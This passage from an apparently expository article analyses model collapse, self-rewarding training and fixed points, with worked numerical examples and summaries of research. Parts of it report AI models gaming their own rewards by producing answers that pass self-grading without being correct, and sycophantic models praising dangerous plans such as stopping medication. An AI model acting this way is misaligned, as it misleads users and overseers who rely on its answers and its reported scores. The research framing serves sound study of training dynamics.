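The fitted variance tends to be slightly too small because samples lie closer to their own average than to the mean of the distribution that produced them. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, give the familiar factor of (n − 1)/n for this bias, where n is the number of samples. With n = 100, each round multiplies the expected variance by 0.99, so about 37 per cent of it is left after 100 rounds (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

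Meanwhile the mean drifts. Its expected squared movement in each round is a hundredth of the current variance, equal to the expected fall in variance. After 100 rounds, the mean is typically about 0.8 of the original standard deviation from its starting point. In the limit the model always produces the same number, which is typically about one original standard deviation from the true mean.

The figure of 37 per cent is an average over many runs, and a few runs with unusually large variances raise it. In the median run, only about 13 per cent of the variance is left after 100 rounds. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 corrects the bias and keeps the expected variance constant, but it doesn't prevent collapse. The median variance still falls to about 36 per cent of its original value after 100 rounds, and the expected squared drift of the mean now grows without limit.

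Larger samples slow the loss of variance. With 10,000 samples per round, the expected variance after 100 rounds is still about 99 per cent of its original value. If the sample size starts at 100 and doubles every round, the expected variance never falls below about 98 per cent of its original value.

Sampling is the only source of error in this example. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists two others: the model may be unable to represent the distribution, and training may not find the best fit. Larger samples do little to reduce either error.

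### Mixing in real data

Now suppose that a share α of each round's training data comes from the real distribution P and the rest from the current model Qₜ. If each new model fits this mixture exactly, then

Qₜ₊₁ = αP + (1 − α)Qₜ

This is the earlier anchored rule applied to whole distributions instead of single numbers. Each round multiplies the gap to the real distribution by 1 − α, so the gap halves about every seven rounds when α = 0.1.

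Zenil and colleagues show that the gap closes even if the share of real data shrinks towards zero, as long as the shares of all the rounds add up to infinity. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, 1/(t + 1) of the gap remains after t rounds. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, their sum is finite and half of the original gap never closes.

These results assume exact fitting. With finite samples, the model fluctuates around P instead of settling there. In the Gaussian example with 100 samples per round and α = 0.1, the typical error of the fitted mean is about 0.22 standard deviations. The error would be 0.10 for a fit to 100 real samples and 0.32 for a fit to only ten real samples. The model's own outputs help because they carry information from the real samples of earlier rounds. With α = 0.01, or about one real sample per round, the error rises to 0.58.

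Imperfect fitting has a similar effect. If each round adds an error of at most δ and keeps a fraction 1 − α of the old error, the total can build up to δ/α, or 10δ when α = 0.1. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) examines this process in diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise. When 10% of the training data is real, the model's distribution spreads out over successive rounds, so accumulated errors don't always make a model's outputs more alike.

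### Replacing old data or accumulating it

The early results differed partly because researchers treated old data differently. In 2023, Bertrand and colleagues proved that retraining on a mixture of real and generated data is stable if the first model is close to the real distribution and the share of real data is large enough. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues, who introduced the term "model collapse", showed that the error can grow without limit when each model trains only on its predecessor's outputs. That same year, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that the error stays bounded if each model trains on all the earlier data plus the new outputs.

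The Gaussian example shows why accumulation helps. The model is first fitted to 100 real samples. Each later round adds 100 of the model's own samples and refits it to the whole pool. By round t, the new batch is 1/t of the pool, so its sampling error moves the mean 1/t as much as it would if the batch replaced the earlier data. The squares of these movements are proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, which add up to about 1.64. The mean squared error of the fitted mean therefore levels off at about 1.6 times its value after the first fit. Turgeman and Tirer prove that it never exceeds twice that value, whatever the batch sizes. They also prove that, with 100 real samples at the start, the expected variance stays above 98 per cent of the true value.

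Without new real data, however, the model settles at a random point near the first fit instead of approaching the true distribution. This happens because every distribution is still a fixed point of exact copying and the steps eventually become too small to move the model far.

Turgeman and Tirer then add new real data to each batch, assuming the designer can't tell which samples are real. For each round, they multiply the real share of the new batch by the batch's share of the pool. The model converges to the true distribution if and only if the sum of these products is infinite. Under replacement, the batch is the whole pool, so the products are the real shares and the condition matches the one Zenil and colleagues give. The condition is stricter under accumulation. For example, real shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on are enough under replacement with exact fitting, but not under accumulation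 with equal batches. Any constant share above zero is enough in both cases.

Convergence can nevertheless be extremely slow under accumulation. If more than half of each new batch is real, the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the size of the pool, as it would with only real data. If the real share α is less than half, the error falls in proportion to 1/N^(2α). Halving the error then takes a pool 32 times as large when α = 0.1 and about 10¹⁵ times as large when α = 0.01. In the latter case, the proof of convergence is of almost no use for predicting the error after any number of rounds that a developer could run.

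| Scheme | Real data in each new batch | Long-run result for the Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| Replace | None | The model collapses to a single value |
| Replace | Fixed share, fixed sample size | The model fluctuates around the truth |
| Accumulate | None | The model settles near the first fit |
| Accumulate | Fixed share | The model converges to the truth, slowly if the share is small |

So accumulation reduces sampling noise but corrects initial errors slowly. With α = 0.1, an initial error in the mean halves in about seven rounds under replacement, but under accumulation it halves only once the pool has grown about a thousandfold. Reliably detecting generated samples would help most when they dominate the pool. Turgeman and Tirer calculate that, in a pool of a million samples of which 5 to 10 per cent are real, keeping only the real ones would increase the effective amount of data about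 a thousandfold.

Turgeman and Tirer also tested accumulation on a small diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs. When new batches contained any real images, the score for image quality was better than its initial value in every later round. With no new real images, the score never improved, but it didn't deteriorate without limit. When generated images made up a large part of each batch, improvement eventually stopped, which the Gaussian theory does not predict. They suggest that the simple training method or the small model may be responsible.

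Some researchers dispute that accumulation solves the problem. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reports an argument that it only delays collapse, and *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that proofs that accumulation works require regularity conditions. The Gaussian results can't settle this for large networks, because errors from a network's limited capacity or imperfect training may not average out as sampling errors do.

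### When people choose which outputs to keep

People often select which outputs reach the next training set, for example by posting only the best of several generated images. Exact self-imitation doesn't push the model in any particular direction, but selection pushes it toward the kinds of outputs people choose.

*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) extends a 2024 analysis of this process by Ferbach and colleagues to people who disagree with one another and choose inconsistently. In each round, the current model produces K candidates and a person picks one, with higher-rated candidates more likely to be chosen. The next model fits a mixture that gives weight α to a fixed reference distribution and 1 − α to the selected outputs. The reference can be the initial model or an estimate of the real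 data.

Suppose that a model's answers are either polite or blunt, and that people who see one of each choose the polite one three times in four. If K = 2 and a share p of the model's answers are polite, the share among the selected answers is

S(p) = p² + 2p(1 − p) × ¾ = 1.5p − 0.5p²

Without a reference (α = 0), a model that starts at 50 per cent polite moves to 62.5 per cent, then 74 per cent, and passes 99 per cent after eight rounds. With a reference, the fixed point is a compromise between the reference and what people prefer. If the reference is half polite and α = 0.6, the fixed point is about 58 per cent polite. Lowering α to 0.1 raises the fixed point to about 90 per cent.

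Zhao and colleagues prove that if K(1 − α) is below 1, retraining has exactly one fixed point and converges to it from any starting model. They measure the distance between two models as the largest difference in the probability the models give to any set of outputs. If this distance is d, we can pair samples from the two models so that each pair differs with probability d. The chance that any of K pairs differs is then at most Kd, so selection increases the distance by at most a factor of K. Mixing in the reference multiplies the distance by 1 − α, so a full round is a contraction whenever K(1 − α) < 1. With K = 2 and α = 0.6, the distance to the fixed point falls by at least 20 per cent each round.

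To meet this condition, reference data must make up more than half of the training data when K = 2, and more than 90 per cent when K = 10. Retraining can still converge when the condition fails. With the half-polite reference and α = 0.1, K(1 − α) is 1.8, yet every starting model in the example converges to 90 per cent polite.

The equation can have more than one fixed point, though. If the reference contains only blunt answers and α = 0.1, the equation becomes p = 0.9(1.5p − 0.5p²), which has solutions at 0 and about 0.78. Retraining converges to about 78 per cent polite answers unless the model starts with none, in which case it stays at 0. Whenever K(1 − α) is above 1, a strong enough preference produces two fixed points in the same way. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether retraining always converges when 0 < α ≤ (K − 1)/K.

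They do have results for two cases outside the contraction theorem:

- **No reference data (α = 0).** The model converges to the highest-rated outputs among those it could produce at the start, provided that it initially gave them some probability. However, an arbitrarily small change in the ratings can lead to a completely different limit. If people choose polite answers 50.1 per cent of the time, the model ends up always polite, and at 49.9 per cent it ends up always blunt.
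- **Infinitely many candidates.** Under some further conditions, retraining converges for any α above zero if the highest-rated outputs have positive probability under the reference. One of those conditions excludes the all-blunt reference, because the reference must cover everything that the initial model can produce.

When K(1 − α) is below 1, the reference also limits the effect of errors in the ratings. With K = 2 and α = 0.6, changing every rating by up to 0.01 moves the model by at most one percentage point, however long training continues. These theorems all assume that each new model fits its training distribution exactly, so they describe the fixed points of an ideal procedure and don't account for the effects of finite samples.

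### Do a model's tendencies grow stronger?

The same loop might amplify a specific tendency, such as flattery, in later models. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested this over a few training cycles in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.

They gave models one of seven traits by training them on a few examples:

- "bliss", a mystical and effusive tone
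- "lucky", a superstitious optimism
- sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user
- hopelessness
- misanthropy
- pessimism about the shares of the chipmaker NVIDIA
- misalignment, which they produced with risky financial advice

The resulting seed model answered open-ended questions about everyday problems, and its answers became the training data for the next cycle. In the basic design, each cycle trained a fresh copy of the initial model, so the trait could pass from one model to the next only through the data.

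For each trait, another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the answers to 12 test questions from 1 to 100. Roe and colleagues counted a run as amplification if the score at cycle 4 or later was at least 15 points above the seed model's. This threshold is meant to exceed the noise in the scores, but one high score in a late cycle is enough to meet it. A trait that grows by two points per cycle, however, wouldn't reach it until cycle 8.

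| Training in each cycle | Models | Starting point of each cycle | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, on chat answers | Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.3-70B | Initial model | Mostly persistence or decay |
| Supervised, on free-form documents | Four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters | Initial model | Amplification in 12 of 270 runs |
| Preference training | Qwen3-4B | Previous cycle's model | Frequent amplification |
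| Preference training | Qwen3-4B | Initial model | Almost no amplification |

In supervised training, a model learns to imitate the previous model's outputs. The results depended heavily on small details. With 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 sampled answers per cycle, the lucky trait grew, but with 26 seed examples it nearly vanished by cycle 6. With larger samples of 250 or 1,000 answers, the bliss trait stayed roughly constant, and in longer runs it persisted for at least 20 cycles without growing.

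Roe and colleagues then repeated several supervised runs that had shown amplification, using new random seeds. When they reused the original seed model, 43 of 170 repeats showed amplification, and 36 of those involved hopelessness. When they also retrained the seed model, only 1 of 170 did. This figure probably understates how often an existing trait would grow, because many of the retrained seed models hardly had the trait. In the hopelessness runs, two extra seed examples could turn a weak trait into a moderately strong one.

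The preference experiments used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the chosen one more likely relative to the rejected one. The previous cycle's model supplied the chosen answers and the initial model the rejected ones, as if users always preferred the newest model. When each cycle continued from the previous model, the bliss and lucky traits grew strongly, misanthropy grew moderately and misalignment hardly grew. Amplification almost disappeared when each cycle restarted from the initial model. It then occurred only with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and the scores stopped rising after the second cycle.

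Restarting each cycle of preference training from the initial model can make the trait decay instead of grow, as a rough calculation shows. Let x be the strength of the trait, with the initial model at 0, and suppose that each cycle moves the model by a fraction g of the difference between the chosen and rejected answers. If training continues from the previous model, x becomes x + gx, so with g = 0.2 the trait grows by 20 per cent per cycle. If training restarts from the same initial model each time, x becomes gx, and the trait decays when g is below 1.

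Supervised training has no rejected answers to push the model away from. A restarted model moves some fraction of the way from 0 to x, and more data brings that fraction closer to 1, which fits the observation that bliss persisted with larger samples. A model that continues from its predecessor already matches its target, so the trait should stay the same. Roe and colleagues found no significant amplification when they tried continued training with documents. The calculation doesn't explain the rare supervised runs in which a trait did grow.

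Amplification usually made the answers less coherent. The lucky model ended up repeating lucky emojis, and the misaligned model produced short, repetitive insults. Roe and colleagues see this as a partial safeguard, since developers would notice such a model. But their sycophantic models often remained fluent while praising dangerous plans, such as stopping medication. Preference training also preserved coherence better, although sentences became much shorter by cycle 4. Roe and colleagues therefore consider continued preference training the most worrying case, especially for traits that users tend to reward.

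The experiments used small datasets, single-turn questions and two families of models, and Roe and colleagues don't claim that the results extend to the largest training runs. Other researchers have found amplification in different settings. For example, Wang and colleagues (2025), cited by Roe and colleagues, found that a political bias grew as GPT-2, an older model, was trained repeatedly on its own articles. Near a fixed point, we would expect the score to stay constant, as it did over 20 cycles, but the score came from only 12 questions about one trait, so the rest of the model may still have been changing.

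## What happens when a model supplies its own reward?

When people choose which outputs to keep for training, they push a model towards what they prefer. A model can also grade its own answers and then be trained to make the highly graded ones more likely. The objective to maximize is then J(θ', θ), the reward of policy θ' as graded by model θ, and the grades need not be checked against anything outside the model.

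### Reward by majority vote

In the simplest version, the model answers the same question many times, and the training program treats the most common answer as correct. Each sample that gives this answer gets a reward of 1, and the others get 0, so the model doesn't need to write a judgement of its answers.

Suppose a question has only two possible answers and the model gives the right one 60 per cent of the time. In a majority vote over 1,001 samples, the right answer will almost certainly win, so training makes it more likely. If the model gives the right answer only 40 per cent of the time, the wrong answer will almost certainly win and become more likely instead.

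The size of each change depends on β, the strength of a penalty for departing from the current model. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show that the best reply to this reward raises the probability p of the winning answer to

p' = p e^{1/β} / (p e^{1/β} + 1 − p)

This multiplies the odds of the winning answer by e^{1/β}. If β is about 1.44, the odds double every round.

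| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, starting at 60% | 60% | 75% | 86% | 92% | 96% | 98% | 99% |
| Right answers, starting at 40% | 40% | 25% | 14% | 8% | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| Average reward in both cases | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The average reward is the share of samples that agree with the vote, so it doesn't show which of the two answers the model is learning. At 0 and 100 per cent, all the samples agree, the reward is at its maximum of 1 and further training changes nothing, so both are fixed points. Training also leaves an even split unchanged on average, but that balance is unstable, as in the earlier vote among three answers.

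He et al. prove that the model converges to the answer that won the first vote, assuming the winner never changes. With few samples, the winner can change. In a vote among seven samples, an answer with a probability of 60 per cent loses 29 per cent of the time, and training then rewards the other answer for that round.

If a model starts with a 60 per cent chance of answering correctly on 60 of 100 such questions and a 40 per cent chance on the rest, its initial accuracy is 52 per cent. Training raises this to 60 per cent, the accuracy a majority vote would have had at the start. If the questions don't affect one another, training can't raise it further. When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes, for example with 40 per cent against three wrong answers with 20 per cent each.

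Unlike most self-referential objectives, this one has a potential function. With many votes, a small change to the model doesn't change which answer wins, except at a tie. The second-slot gradient is therefore zero, and a stop-gradient step is the same as a full-gradient step. Apart from the penalty, training climbs

Φ(θ) = E_x max_a p_θ(a | x)

which is the probability of the commonest answer a, averaged over questions x. However, this function measures agreement, not accuracy. It reaches its maximum of 1 for any model that always gives the same answer to the same question, including one that answers "7" to every question.

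### Early gains and later collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, 2025) tested majority-vote reward on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised for mathematics. At each step, the model gave 32 answers to each of 16 problems. The researchers trained it separately on three collections: 12,000 problems from the MATH dataset, 919 from past papers of the AIME (an American school competition), and 17,398 from the DAPO dataset, mostly competition problems. For comparison, they ran the same training with rewards based on the true answers.

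Training on votes raised the model's accuracy on newer competition problems to a peak of roughly twice its initial value, whichever collection it trained on. With MATH and the AIME papers, this peak matched that of training on true answers. With DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at about three-quarters of what training on true answers eventually achieved, and then fell sharply. Longer training on MATH also ended in a sharp fall.

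The reward jumped just as accuracy fell. After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This behavior is one of the maxima of Φ. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that training converges to it when it is easier to learn than solving the problems. That would explain why the collapse came sooner on DAPO, whose problems are harder than those in MATH.

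They tried three remedies:

- **Stopping early.** They held out 1 per cent of DAPO with its true answers and stopped when accuracy on it peaked. Accuracy on the other tests was then also close to its peak.
- **Using easier problems.** They trained on the easiest third of DAPO, which they selected either with the true answers or by how strongly the votes agreed. Training stayed stable for three passes through the data, and accuracy came close to that of training on true answers for the whole of DAPO.
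- **Storing the votes.** They took the majority answers from the initial model once and trained on those. This also kept training stable, with accuracy comparable to the best of the original method.

Storing the votes removes the reward for giving the same answer to every problem. A model that always answers "7" gets a perfect reward when the votes are fresh, but with stored votes it is rewarded only on problems where the initial model's most common answer was 7.

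### How far the gains go

He et al. looked for settings that would prevent the collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with five rewards computed from the model's own outputs: majority voting and four measures of its confidence in its text. They tuned each reward separately, but the model eventually lost accuracy under nearly all the settings. Even with the most stable combination, it collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

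The rewards failed in different ways. One multiplied the probabilities of all the words in an answer, which favours short answers, and the model's answers became too short. Two others rewarded low average uncertainty over the words. Repeated text is easy to predict, so the model began to repeat itself. The model declined more slowly when the reward came from majority voting or a measure called self-certainty.

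He and colleagues also trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a confidence reward. In 22 cases, training only made the model more confident in its initial answer, right or wrong. In the other three, it changed whether the model's preferred answer was correct.

The amount of data also affected stability over 600 steps of majority-vote training: runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while runs with 512 or more collapsed. Training on 32 problems where the vote was almost always wrong still improved accuracy on other problems. He and colleagues suggest that a small dataset changes the model only locally, and that greater confidence can carry over to problems where the model's preferred answer is right.

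They call the eventual collapse inevitable, but the runs on small datasets didn't collapse, and neither did one Qwen model with additional training. Its rewards stayed more than 80 per cent accurate throughout, while the accuracy of a related model with less training fell to nearly zero by step 200. Longer runs might have collapsed, but the experiments don't establish that they would.

Other studies find that the starting model matters. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), training with majority voting as the reward stayed stable for a small maths-specialised model on mathematics but failed for a general model on science questions. Training with self-certainty as the reward collapsed in both cases. *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* (2026) attributes success or failure to the initial model's ability to reason logically.

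He and colleagues use this dependence as a test for choosing a model. They train each candidate on its own votes, with settings that hasten the collapse, and count the steps until fewer than 1 per cent of the rewards are accurate. Among seven models the count ranged from 14 to 195 steps, and models that lasted longer generally gained more from training on true answers. The test used less than a fifth of the computation of the full training runs it was meant to replace. All these models are small by current standards, so the step counts may not carry over to larger ones.

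### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, use the term *sharpening* for training that concentrates a model on responses it already rates highly. Such training can't create new information, but it can make the model's existing knowledge easier to use. A language model can quickly compute the probability of a given response, but finding the most probable response can be extremely hard. Sharpening trains the model to produce directly what it could otherwise find only by generating many responses and comparing them.

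In Huang and colleagues' main analysis, the reward for a response is the logarithm of its probability under the frozen initial model. The simplest method samples N responses to each prompt, keeps the one with the highest reward and trains the model to imitate it. This works only if the highest-rated response is among the samples. If its probability is 1 per cent, 50 samples contain it about 40 per cent of the time and 300 samples about 95 per cent. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed grows roughly in proportion to the average of 1/q, where q is the probability of the highest-rated response.

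Sharpening improves accuracy when the highest-rated response is right more often than the model's usual response, and the model produces it often enough for training to find it. Whether the first condition holds depends on the reward. Suppose a model reaches the right answer through ten different explanations, each with a probability of 6 per cent, and the wrong answer through two explanations with 20 per cent each. A majority vote over answers picks the right one, which has a total probability of 60 per cent, but a reward for the most probable text picks one of the wrong explanations.

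Huang and colleagues first tested, without any training, whether a response's probability is a useful guide to its accuracy. Picking the most probable of 50 responses was more accurate than sampling one response, for every model and task they tried. It didn't always beat greedy decoding, the standard method, which chooses the most probable word at each step. It did worse when the model was weak at the task, or when the most probable responses were so short that they skipped the reasoning.

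Training the small model Phi3.5-Mini on the selected responses gave a relative accuracy gain of 19 per cent on MATH over greedy decoding from the initial model. The gain was 12 per cent on a set of logic questions and only 2 per cent on easier school mathematics. Huang and colleagues report the best point in each run, so these figures don't show whether the gains would have lasted.

### Models that grade written answers

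A majority vote needs answers that a program can match, such as numbers. For a letter or advice, the model can instead grade each response. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested this with Llama 2 70B in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They first trained it on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of grading, selected because they agreed with human rankings. The model then wrote four responses to each new prompt and graded them out of 5. The researchers used DPO to train it to prefer the highest-graded response over the lowest-graded one, and the resulting model wrote and graded the responses for the next round.

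Two rounds of training raised the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 9.9 to 20.4 per cent, with GPT-4 as the judge. The model's agreement with human rankings of paired responses also rose, from 78.7 to 81.7 per cent, although the new training data contained no grading examples. However, the average response more than doubled in length. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length is correlated with estimated quality, so some of the gain in win rate may reflect longer answers more than better ones. They also found little improvement in mathematics and expected the gains to level off.

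Later work found that the gains could reverse. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) reports three rounds of self-grading with a Llama 3 model, in which the win rate rose from 20.3 to 21.8 per cent, then fell to 16.9 per cent. Reusing the same prompts in every round may have contributed. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addresses the weakness in mathematics by having the model grade each step of a solution.

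A model can also learn to write answers that earn better grades without being more accurate. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), Gemma-3-12B was trained on the grades it gave its own answers to school mathematics problems. After one round, the share of answers that passed its grading rose by 16 to 21 percentage points in three of five runs, while the share of correct answers hardly changed. A separate model also accepted over 60 per cent of the wrong answers from two of those runs, up from about 35 per cent.

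The experiment also used a different reward, for which a separate model solved each problem without seeing Gemma's answer and then compared the two answers. This check accepted only about 0.5 per cent of wrong answers. Its greater reliability prevented false gains, but accuracy didn't clearly improve within a single round with this reward either.

Self-grading is more likely to work when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. He and colleagues had models combine given numbers to reach a target, then check their own solutions. A version of Qwen3-1.7B trained to follow instructions improved from just over 60 per cent to more than 80 per cent. In runs with less extensively trained models, checking became less accurate at first, as the models found wrong answers that passed, but its accuracy then recovered. He and colleagues class this reward as external because arithmetic doesn't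 depend on the model. But the model does the checking, so the reward is reliable only while the model checks correctly.

### Frozen and updated judges

If the designer keeps a frozen copy of the initial model, θ₀, as the judge, the reward J(θ', θ₀) depends only on the policy θ', so it is an ordinary fixed objective. When the judge changes along with the model, the second argument of J changes too, and there is no longer a common scale for comparing policies. *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a frozen judge so that the objective doesn't change during training.

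With the log-probability reward, a frozen judge and an updated one lead to different results. Suppose the judge gives two answers probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent, and the penalty for departing from the judge has strength 1. Training to the optimum squares both probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, which gives 69 and 31 per cent. With a frozen judge, training stops there. If the updated model becomes the judge after each round, the squaring repeats, and the first answer rises to 84, 96 and then 99.8 per cent.

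Freezing the judge doesn't by itself prevent extreme results. Without the penalty, the best reply to a frozen judge would also be to give the first answer every time, but the designer can work this out in advance from the judge alone.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse the updated version in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*. They define a *condition number*, the average of 1/q, where q is now the probability of the current model's most likely response. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the influence of the initial condition number shrinks exponentially over the rounds. They say this explains how self-rewarding overcomes a poor starting model.

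But a low condition number means only that the model is confident, and it doesn't measure accuracy. In the example, a model that starts with the right answer at 60 per cent and one that starts with it at 40 per cent have the same condition number in every round, yet the first ends up always right and the second always wrong. The contraction applies only to the condition number, while the models themselves move apart. So the theorem explains how an uncertain model becomes confident, but whether it also becomes more accurate depends on which answers it favoured at the start.

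A drawback of freezing the judge is that it may grade new kinds of answers badly. In *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026), an unmodified language model graded the reasoning of a model in training and gave 573 of 600 samples a perfect score. A reward that is almost the same for every answer gives training little to optimise. A reward model trained for the task led to better results on all the coding benchmarks.

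Updating the judge can fix this if the update adds reliable information. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes RLER, a method that refits a separate reward model on the robot's own attempts between rounds. After two rounds, success rose from 64 to 84 per cent on one real task and from 60 to 86 per cent on another, 8 to 12 percentage points higher than with a frozen reward model. In *J-Zero* (2026), a judge that changed along with the model improved from 92.6 to 94.0 per cent on a separate test of comparing answers.

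Both cases had a measure of success outside the training reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that without one, a judge and a policy that adapt to each other can settle on shared shortcuts. It cites evidence that self-generated rewards often fail to produce a reliable judge unless training also includes human preferences.

Yuan and colleagues' method lies between the two, because it freezes the judge within each round and updates it between rounds. The objective therefore stays fixed during a round, and the designer can test the new judge against human rankings before using it. Freezing the judge slows the feedback but doesn't change the fixed points, as with target networks in reinforcement learning.

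### Learning how to judge

A frozen judge keeps making the same mistakes. In *Learning Normativity* (2020), the alignment researcher Abram Demski argued that we have no perfect judge to freeze for much of what people want from AI. People sometimes give wrong feedback, and any fixed rule for interpreting it may also be wrong. He compared the problem to learning a language correctly from speakers who make mistakes and couldn't write down all the rules.

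Demski therefore wanted a system that could learn at every level, so that people could correct its answers, how it judged answers, and how it learned from corrections. They could also object to how it reached a conclusion, even if the conclusion looked right. A system with a fixed loss function can't fully do this, because the loss determines what counts as successful learning and no feedback can change it.

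Each level needs a standard from the level above, but there is no top level. One solution is to use a single learned judge for all the levels and look for a fixed point, a judge that no alternative beats by its own standard. However, a biased judge can easily meet this condition. A judge that favours short answers, for example, may give its highest grade to another judge with the same bias.

In a discussion of Demski's proposals, one reader suggested stopping the recursion early instead, comparing this to perturbation theory in physics, where each correction is usually smaller than the one before. When people talk, they use simple models of what others are thinking, and after a few layers of refinement it may not matter how crude the first layer was. The reader also doubted that a fixed point would help much unless the starting point was already benign in a strong sense.

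Demski agreed that designers should be sceptical of simply taking a fixed point. He wanted a system's standards to become consistent through sufficiently humanlike deliberation. He suggested limiting the depth of the recursion or stopping it at random, both of which also apply to amplification. But he still thought fixed points could be useful in the design for combining the infinitely many levels into one, while the system gradually built up its understanding of human standards.

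As with errors in amplification, the choice matters less if each level depends only weakly on the one below. If each level passes on 30 per cent of any difference in the level below, less than 1 per cent remains after four levels, so stopping there gives nearly the same judge as the fixed point. If each level passes on the whole difference, adding levels never corrects a bad start, and if each level magnifies the difference, adding levels makes it worse.

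Random stopping can make the fixed point unique even when each level would otherwise pass on the whole difference. If the recursion returns a person's direct judgement wherever it stops, that judgement is an anchor, as it was in amplification. The designer still has to find a person whose direct judgement is a good starting point, and a way of judging that improves on it at each level.

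## Does it help to treat the training procedure as a game?

A model that trains on its own targets or rewards is both the learner and the source of what it learns. We can give these roles to two players, each with its own loss. In the two-slot loss, one player chooses θ' to minimise L(θ', θ), and the other chooses θ to minimise the squared distance ‖θ − θ'‖². At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own choice. The second player's loss is minimised only when θ = θ', and the first player's only when θ' is a best fit to the targets that θ produces, so the equilibria are exactly the fixed points.

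Treating the training procedure as a game helps only if the game belongs to a class with useful theorems, such as two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The translation alone doesn't make the fixed-point equation easier to solve. With a target of θ + 1, the equation still has no solution, and with a majority vote among three answers, it still has three solutions.

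### Zero-sum games and exploitability

Suppose one player chooses x to minimise f(x, y) and the other chooses y to maximise it. If (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) are both equilibria, then

f(x₁, y₁) ≤ f(x₂, y₁) ≤ f(x₂, y₂) ≤ f(x₁, y₂) ≤ f(x₁, y₁)

Each step holds because one player's equilibrium choice is a best reply to the other's. The chain begins and ends with the same number, so all the terms are equal. This means every equilibrium has the same value, called the minimax value. A player who makes an equilibrium choice gets at least this value against any opponent.

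Equal values are reassuring only if the payoff measures something the designer cares about. The majority vote's fixed points also had equal losses, although one was always right and another always wrong. In Go, the payoff is winning, which is what the designer wants.

A player's *exploitability* is how much a best-responding opponent could gain beyond the minimax value. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, the value is 0. If a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, the opponent's best response is to always play paper. This earns ½ − ¼ = 0.25 points per game on average, so the player's exploitability is 0.25. A player who always chooses rock has an exploitability of 1, and one who chooses evenly at random has an exploitability of 0.

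Exploitability gives a common scale for comparing models, which self-referential training usually lacks. Measuring it requires computing a best response, which nobody can do for a game as large as Go. A trained opponent gives only a lower bound on exploitability, because a better opponent may exist.

### Gradient steps and averages

The game f(x, y) = xy has its only equilibrium at (0, 0). If the players take simultaneous gradient steps, x changes by −ηy and y by +ηx, so they circle the equilibrium or spiral away from it, as in the quarter-turn example.

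Over a full circle, the positive and negative values cancel, so the average of the players' choices is close to the equilibrium even though no single choice is. The theory of no-regret learning makes this precise. A player's regret is their average loss minus the lowest average loss they could have had by making one fixed choice against the same moves by the opponent. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard bound for gradient descent with suitably shrinking steps. After T steps on convex losses, the regret is at most 3DG/(2√T), where D is the width of the permitted range and G is the largest possible gradient.

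If f is convex in x and concave in y, and each player's regret is at most r, then the exploitabilities of the two average choices add up to at most 2r. For example, if f(x, y) = xy and both players choose numbers between −1 and 1, then D is 2 and G is 1. After 90,000 steps, each player's regret is below 0.01, so the combined exploitability of the averages is below 0.02.

The current choices don't improve in the same way. Every step moves the players farther from the equilibrium at (0, 0) unless it hits the edge of the range, which leaves x or y at 1 or −1. Unless the players start exactly at the equilibrium, their distance from it eventually reaches 1 and never falls below 1 again. From then on, at least one player has an exploitability of 0.7 or more.

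To get this guarantee, a developer therefore has to deploy the average strategy, not the latest model. Averaging a network's weights doesn't average its behaviour, as the one-neuron example showed, so the developer would have to store many past versions and pick one at random for each use. The regret bound also assumes convex losses, which networks rarely have.

### Games with no good outcome

More sophisticated algorithms can stop the circling on xy. But Letcher (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization*, proves that no reasonable algorithm converges in every game, even if the losses are analytic (a strong form of smoothness) and coercive (they grow without limit as the parameters do). A single loss with these properties always has a minimum. Letcher calls an algorithm reasonable if it converges only to points where each player's gradient with respect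 to its own parameters is zero, and avoids strict maxima. He constructs a two-player game with analytic and coercive losses where the only such zero-gradient point is a strict local maximum for each player, so no reasonable algorithm can converge in that game.

A short example shows how this can happen. One player controls x and has the loss L₁, and the other controls y and has the loss L₂:

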